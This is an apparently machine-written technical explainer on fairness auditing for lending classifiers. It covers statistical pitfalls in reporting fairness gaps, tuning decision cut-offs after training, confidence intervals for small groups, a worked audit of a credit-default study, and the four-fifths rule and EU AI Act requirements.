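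Choosing settings on the test data makes a method look fairer than it is. Suppose five versions of a classifier all have a true gap of 0.02, and each approves about a fifth of people. If the test set is a fifth of the Adult dataset, chance gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 0.009. The smallest of five independent measurements would then average about 0.01, half the true gap. Choosing the version on a separate validation set removes this bias.

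Chance also inflates small gaps, because the absolute value turns a difference in either direction into a positive number. Suppose a test set has 40 good payers in each group, and the classifier approves 70% of the good payers in each group in the long run. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap averages about 0.08. The Arrhythmia test set had about 150 people, and three of the four fairness methods had average gaps between 0.08 and 0.10. Chance alone could produce gaps close to that size.

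The choice of dataset can also mislead. Cruz and Hardt refused to use COMPAS because other researchers had found that it contains biased measurements and features that reveal the label. Wang et al., Padh et al. and Yao et al. all rely on COMPAS. Cruz and Hardt also avoided German Credit, another common benchmark, because it has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and its coding makes each person's sex impossible to recover.

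### Cut-offs set after training

Cruz and Hardt designed their benchmark to remove two of these problems. Researchers often compare methods built on different base models. They also usually require methods that set cut-offs after training to make the groups exactly equal, while allowing other methods a small gap. Exact equality can force the lender to decide some cases at random, but in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of 0.05 makes this unnecessary.

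"Unprocessing", which means choosing each group's cut-off for accuracy alone, helps compare two classifiers when neither is better on both accuracy and fairness. Suppose a fairness-trained classifier has 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.03, while an ordinary one has 80% and a gap of 0.15. If unprocessing raises the first classifier's accuracy to only 79%, the ordinary classifier has the better scores. The lender can then choose the ordinary classifier's cut-offs to allow a gap of 0.03 and check whether its accuracy is still at least 78%.

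The benchmark covered 11,000 models. Five prediction tasks came from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task. Cruz and Hardt ran each task once with four racial groups and once with two, and added a smaller survey of medical spending. They combined four kinds of base model with five fairness methods to get 20 algorithms, including the base models on their own, and trained each algorithm with 50 random settings.

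For each task the procedure was:

1. Train all 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess each one on validation data.
3. Pick the single most accurate model, ignoring fairness.
4. Choose its cut-offs for a series of limits on the equalised-odds gaps, 0.01 apart.
5. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

In every case, the cut-offs gave at least as good a trade-off as any other model, within 95% confidence intervals. This was a demanding test because a single model was compared with whichever of 1,000 models happened to do best on the test data. Among the fairness methods, the reduction to weighted classification and FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints, did best. After unprocessing, models trained with these two methods had about the same accuracy and gap as ordinary models, which suggests that fairness training had changed their decisions more than the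 quality of their scores.

In the version with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method in three of the five tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may produce better scores because they use far more computing time. A lender could therefore train with a fairness method, keep the model's scores and discard its cut-offs.

On the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt show in most detail, no model based on logistic regression, a linear classifier, achieved both high accuracy and small gaps with any fairness method. H is convex only for models whose scores are linear in their weights, so the lender may lose more by choosing a linear classifier than it could gain from a better surrogate.

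Tests with two groups can also be too easy. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalised-odds gap of 0.38 with four groups but only 0.16 with two. On the other four tasks, the two-group gap was below 0.1 before anyone tried to reduce it, and below 0.01 on two of them. Wang and colleagues, like most others who test surrogates, use two groups.

Theory also gives a reason to expect good results from cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, measured by squared error, setting cut-offs is close to the best way to meet equalised odds. Gradient boosting on a million census records may well satisfy that condition, but a linear classifier trained on 300 people may not. Researchers have also constructed examples in which cut-offs are not the best choice. The result was the same on the medical survey, which had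 about 23,000 people for training, but the confidence intervals were much wider.

The benchmark covers only equalised odds and tabular data. None of its five fairness methods is a hinge constraint, so it is only indirect evidence for preferring cut-offs to H. Its best-performing method also requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time. For lenders without that information, the main evidence on H is still Wang and colleagues' tests on four datasets.

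## Checking the finished classifier

Whichever method a lender uses, it still has to find out how the finished classifier treats people it has never seen. A hinge value can't answer this, so the checks use the classifier's decisions:

1. Calculate the true gaps on people whose records played no part in training or tuning.
2. Report each group's selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and error rate, with the number of people behind each one. Put any hinge value beside them, with its formula.
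3. Attach a confidence interval to every gap.
4. Compare the classifier with one that gives everyone the same decision.
5. Move the cut-off slightly and recalculate the gaps.
6. Count who gained and who lost, compared with a classifier trained without the fairness term.

### Fresh records and separate rates

The first check is no longer valid if the lender changes the tolerance after seeing the test results and then tests again on the same people. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) study audits of models that developers keep updating. They keep the audit records out of every update decision, including later ones.

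The separate rates in the second check show whether a gap closed because one group did better or because the other did worse, so Ceross and Zhu report the change in each group's rate alongside the change in the gap.

### Confidence intervals for gaps

A gap measured on a test set is an estimate, and another sample of people would give a different one. The simplest 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For true positive rates (TPR),

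standard error = √( TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₀(1 − TPR₀)/n₀ )

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with a positive label in each group, which may be far smaller than the group sizes.

The formula fails for very small samples. The lender approves both good payers in group 1, so that group adds nothing to the standard error, even though two people are too few to establish its rate exactly. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models on subgroups, uses the Wilson interval for rates like this. For group 1, the interval runs from 34% to 100%. For group 0, where the lender approves one of two good payers, it runs from 9% to 91%. The eight applicants are therefore far too few to show that the classifier treats the groups differently.

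In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose how to compare selection rates by sample size. They use the simple interval if each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions. Otherwise they simulate many pairs of rates that are plausible given the counts, and take the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. They also calculate how large a group must be for a test to be useful. If the classifier refuses half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any group smaller than 35, even if everybody in the group is refused.

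Finding no significant gap in a small group is weak evidence of fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that counts a gap as zero whenever its uncertainty interval includes zero, and otherwise counts only the part that chance can't explain. This keeps a developer from trying to correct gaps that are only noise, but an auditor who reported only this number would hide large, uncertain gaps in the smallest groups.

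A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap matters, say 0.05. The classifier passes if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive, and the lender needs more data.

The interval should be for the signed gap, because taking the absolute value inflates small gaps and so distorts comparisons between classifiers. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model's absolute gap averages about 2 points by chance, while the new model's is barely inflated, so the audit shows an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging audits from ten periods makes the result more stable but doesn't reduce this error. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*,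 corrected for this kind of inflation on a real dataset, and differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

The type of interval can change the verdict too. Many auditors use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test records thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of the results, and the basic version reflects that range around the original estimate, so both have the same width. Ceross and Zhu compared them in 2,000 simulated audits, with a margin of half a percentage point:

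| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |

The basic intervals led to far more verdicts, but 13 of the wrong ones were that updating had reduced the gap when it hadn't. An auditor who tries both kinds of interval and keeps the more decisive one will be wrong more often, so the choice belongs in the audit plan.

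If an auditor calculates separate 95% intervals for 20 groups, about one of them will miss the true value by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs bounds that hold for all the groups at once. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work for this because estimates for tiny groups vary too much, so the method gives those groups less weight when it calculates the size of the correction.

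### Constant classifiers and small changes in the cut-off

Refusing everyone also closes the gaps, so a small gap is an achievement only if the classifier predicts clearly better than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision. The comparison should use the lender's measure of cost, because a classifier can have a lower cost than a constant one while being less accurate.

For the fifth check, the lender applies one new cut-off to everybody. These are the gaps for the original eight applicants:

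| Cut-off | Demographic parity | True positive rate | False positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

When a test set has few people, the gaps between groups jump as the cut-off moves. The same can happen in a large test set if many people in one group score just above or below the cut-off. Because the scale of the scores is arbitrary, moving the cut-off until the overall approval rate changes by one or two percentage points makes more sense than moving it by a fixed amount.

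The full version of this check is to plot an ROC curve for each group, which shows its false and true positive rates as the cut-off moves. Cruz and Hardt use these curves to choose cut-offs, but they also help explain a gap. If the two groups' curves coincide, the scores separate good payers from defaulters equally well in both groups, and different cut-offs can remove the gap. If one curve lies below the other, the classifier predicts less well for that group, and closing both equalised-odds gaps means making worse decisions about the other group.

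### Who gained and who lost

In their study of within-group fairness, Kim and colleagues cross-tabulated the decisions of two neural networks on the Adult test data, one with no fairness term and one with a penalty on the hinge demographic parity gap.

| | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,421 | 10,860 |
| Positive decisions without the penalty | 479 | 2,808 |
| Gained a positive decision | 350 | 86 |
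| Lost a positive decision | 13 | 945 |
| Positive decisions with the penalty | 816 | 1,949 |

The true gap fell from 17 points to 3. More than half of the reduction came from a lower rate of positive decisions in the advantaged group, and 522 fewer people got a positive decision overall. Another 99 people's decisions changed in the opposite direction to the one the penalty was meant to produce, with 13 people in the disadvantaged group losing a positive decision and 86 in the advantaged group gaining one. These cases are worth reading individually, since a lender would find them hardest to justify to the people concerned.

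An extra constraint against such moves cut them from 99 to 46 with no loss of accuracy. But the total number of positive decisions fell further, to 2,343, and the number of people in the disadvantaged group who gained fell from 350 to 224. On the Bank Marketing and law-school data, the hinge penalty alone narrowed the gap by moving both groups' rates in the same direction.

Counting changed decisions can also show that a fairness method did nothing. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fixes for vendor-controlled early warning systems. A method called Bias Mitigation changed 706 decisions when the sensitive attribute was residency, 86 when it was age and none when it was gender. It also selected the group to help by size, treating the smallest as the deprived one. The same evaluation calculated an interval for every group's rates, including those of a group of 42 people, where a rate of 50% is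 uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

### Auditing a credit-default study

In the credit-default study by Song and colleagues, the sensitive group is borrowers under 25. Their support vector machine uses age only for its linear fairness penalty. They split the 150,000 records into five parts, trained on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every borrower had a prediction.

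Without the penalty, the equal opportunity gap was 0.1273. At λ = 0.9 it was 0.0015, and the weighted risk had barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. At λ = 2, beyond the range where the training problem is well behaved, the gap was 0.489. Song and colleagues conclude that a lender can remove almost all of the disparity with almost no effect on the weighted risk.

An auditor should first check what the positive label means. Here it means a serious delinquency within two years, so a true positive is a borrower whom the lender correctly flags as likely to default. That is a success for the lender, but the borrower could be refused a loan or charged more. The penalty raises young borrowers' default scores, which implies that the original classifier caught a smaller share of young defaulters than of older ones. Closing this gap means flagging more young people, although a reader who sees "equal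 opportunity" would probably expect fewer to be flagged.

For a young person who would repay, the rate that matters is the false positive rate, the share of non-defaulters whom the lender wrongly flags. The eight-applicant example instead counts people who would repay as positives, and under those labels the gap in this rate is the equal opportunity gap. Song and colleagues don't report this gap.

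The next question is how many people are behind the result. The paper doesn't give the following counts, rates and standard errors, but they can be worked out from its published figures:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 2,070 | 147,930 |
| Defaulters | 217 | 9,809 |
| Share who default | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Defaulters flagged, without the penalty | 24% | 37% |
| Standard error of that rate | 0.029 | 0.005 |

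With 217 young defaulters, changing the prediction for one of them changes the group's true positive rate by 1/217, or about 0.005. The reported gap of 0.0015 is less than a third of that. If the penalty brings both groups' true positive rates to about 0.36, the standard error for young borrowers is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 217), or about 0.033, and the older group adds almost nothing to the standard error of the gap. The 95% interval for the gap is then about ±0.065 around the estimate, so the result is inconclusive under a margin of 0.05. To narrow the interval to ±0.02, the lender would need about 1.6 million records with the same mix of borrowers.

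The evidence that the penalty reduced the gap is much stronger. By the same calculation, the original gap of 0.127 has an interval from about 0.07 to 0.19, well above zero. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval for the reduction from about 0.04 to 0.21. Accounting for the fact that both classifiers made predictions for the same people would normally narrow this interval.

The paper shows error bars of two standard errors, calculated across the five parts. But each part contains only about 43 young defaulters, of whom the original classifier flagged about ten. With only five values, two standard errors give about 88% confidence even if the parts are independent. A 95% interval would need 2.8 standard errors.

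The value λ = 0.9 was chosen using the same predictions that produced the reported gap of 0.0015. If the true gap were exactly zero, a fresh sample of this size would still show an absolute gap of about 0.026 on average, 17 times the reported figure. The reported gap therefore reflects how closely λ fits this sample more than how the classifier would treat new borrowers. Between 0 and 0.9, each increase of 0.1 in λ changed the gap by about 0.014 on average, so a slightly different λ would have produced a noticeably different result. To avoid this, the lender can choose λ using only the four training parts each time, then measure the gap on the fifth.

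The stable risk is an average over all borrowers, so it also doesn't rule out serious harm to young borrowers, who make up only 1.4% of the records. Suppose the penalty led the lender to wrongly flag another 10% of young non-defaulters, about 185 people. A false alarm has a weight of 0.2, so the risk would rise by 0.2 × 185/150,000, or about 0.0002, which is as small as the change in the paper.

The classifier passes the comparison with a constant classifier that flags nobody. The constant classifier has a risk of 0.8 × 0.0668 = 0.053 and a gap of zero, and the trained classifiers reduce that risk by about a quarter. The original classifier would fail if the comparison used plain accuracy, because its accuracy is about 92.7% and the constant classifier's is 93.3%.

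Finally, the study splits age into two groups at 25. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, warn that reducing an attribute with many values to two may not capture discrimination precisely. Here, a 26-year-old and an 80-year-old are in the same group, so a disadvantage for retired borrowers would not show up.

### Which gap to report when they conflict

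When groups repay at different rates, a classifier generally can't close every gap. Suppose 60% of applicants in group 1 and 30% in group 0 would repay. The lender approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in each group, so both equalised-odds gaps are zero. The approval rates are:

- group 1: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- group 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The demographic parity gap is 0.21. When the equalised-odds gaps are zero, as they are here, it equals the difference in repayment rates (0.3) times the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.7). Demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the lender approves defaulters as often as good payers.

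To raise group 0's approval rate to 62%, the lender would have to approve 21 more of every 100 applicants. Only three of the people it now refuses would repay, so at least 18 of the 21 would default. Group 0's false positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 46%, while group 1's would stay at 20%.

The choice of which gap to report first depends mainly on whether the lender trusts the labels, because demographic parity ignores them. If the repayment records are sound, the report should lead with the equalised-odds gaps, starting with the error that harms people most, which in lending is usually refusing someone who would have repaid. The demographic parity gap should come first if the records reflect unfair treatment, for example if earlier lenders caused some of group 0's defaults by charging it more.

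The lender should choose the criterion before seeing the results and publish the other gaps as well. Otherwise it can pick whichever criterion the classifier meets. The size of the conflict between criteria varies a great deal. In the credit-default data, a classifier with the same true and false positive rates in both age bands, with both rates close to the original classifier's, would flag young borrowers only 1.3 percentage points more often than older ones.

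### What official rules ask for

The best-known official standard is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which sets a threshold of 0.8 for the ratio of selection rates. The rule concerns outcomes, so an employer can't satisfy it by reporting an H of 1.1 or a hinge-loss gap of zero.

Ferrara and colleagues describe the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between the rates, but that is a weaker test. If an employer selects 10% of one group and 5% of another, the difference is only 0.05, but the ratio is 0.5, which fails the rule. The ratio also depends on which decision counts as positive. If a lender flags 6% of older borrowers and 10% of younger ones as risky, the ratio of approval rates is 0.90/0.94 = 0.96, but the ratio of flagging rates is 0.6. The rule is about selection, so it compares the rates of the favourable decision.

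European law is less specific about measurement. Song and colleagues cite the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects people from age discrimination but sets no numerical test. Ceross and Zhu cite Articles 9(2) and 72 of the EU AI Act, which require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, including those to fundamental rights, throughout a system's life and to monitor it once it is on the market. Neither article specifies which gap to measure or how large it may be. A lender subject to them still has to choose its own measure and margin, and repeat the checks on new borrowers after each update.
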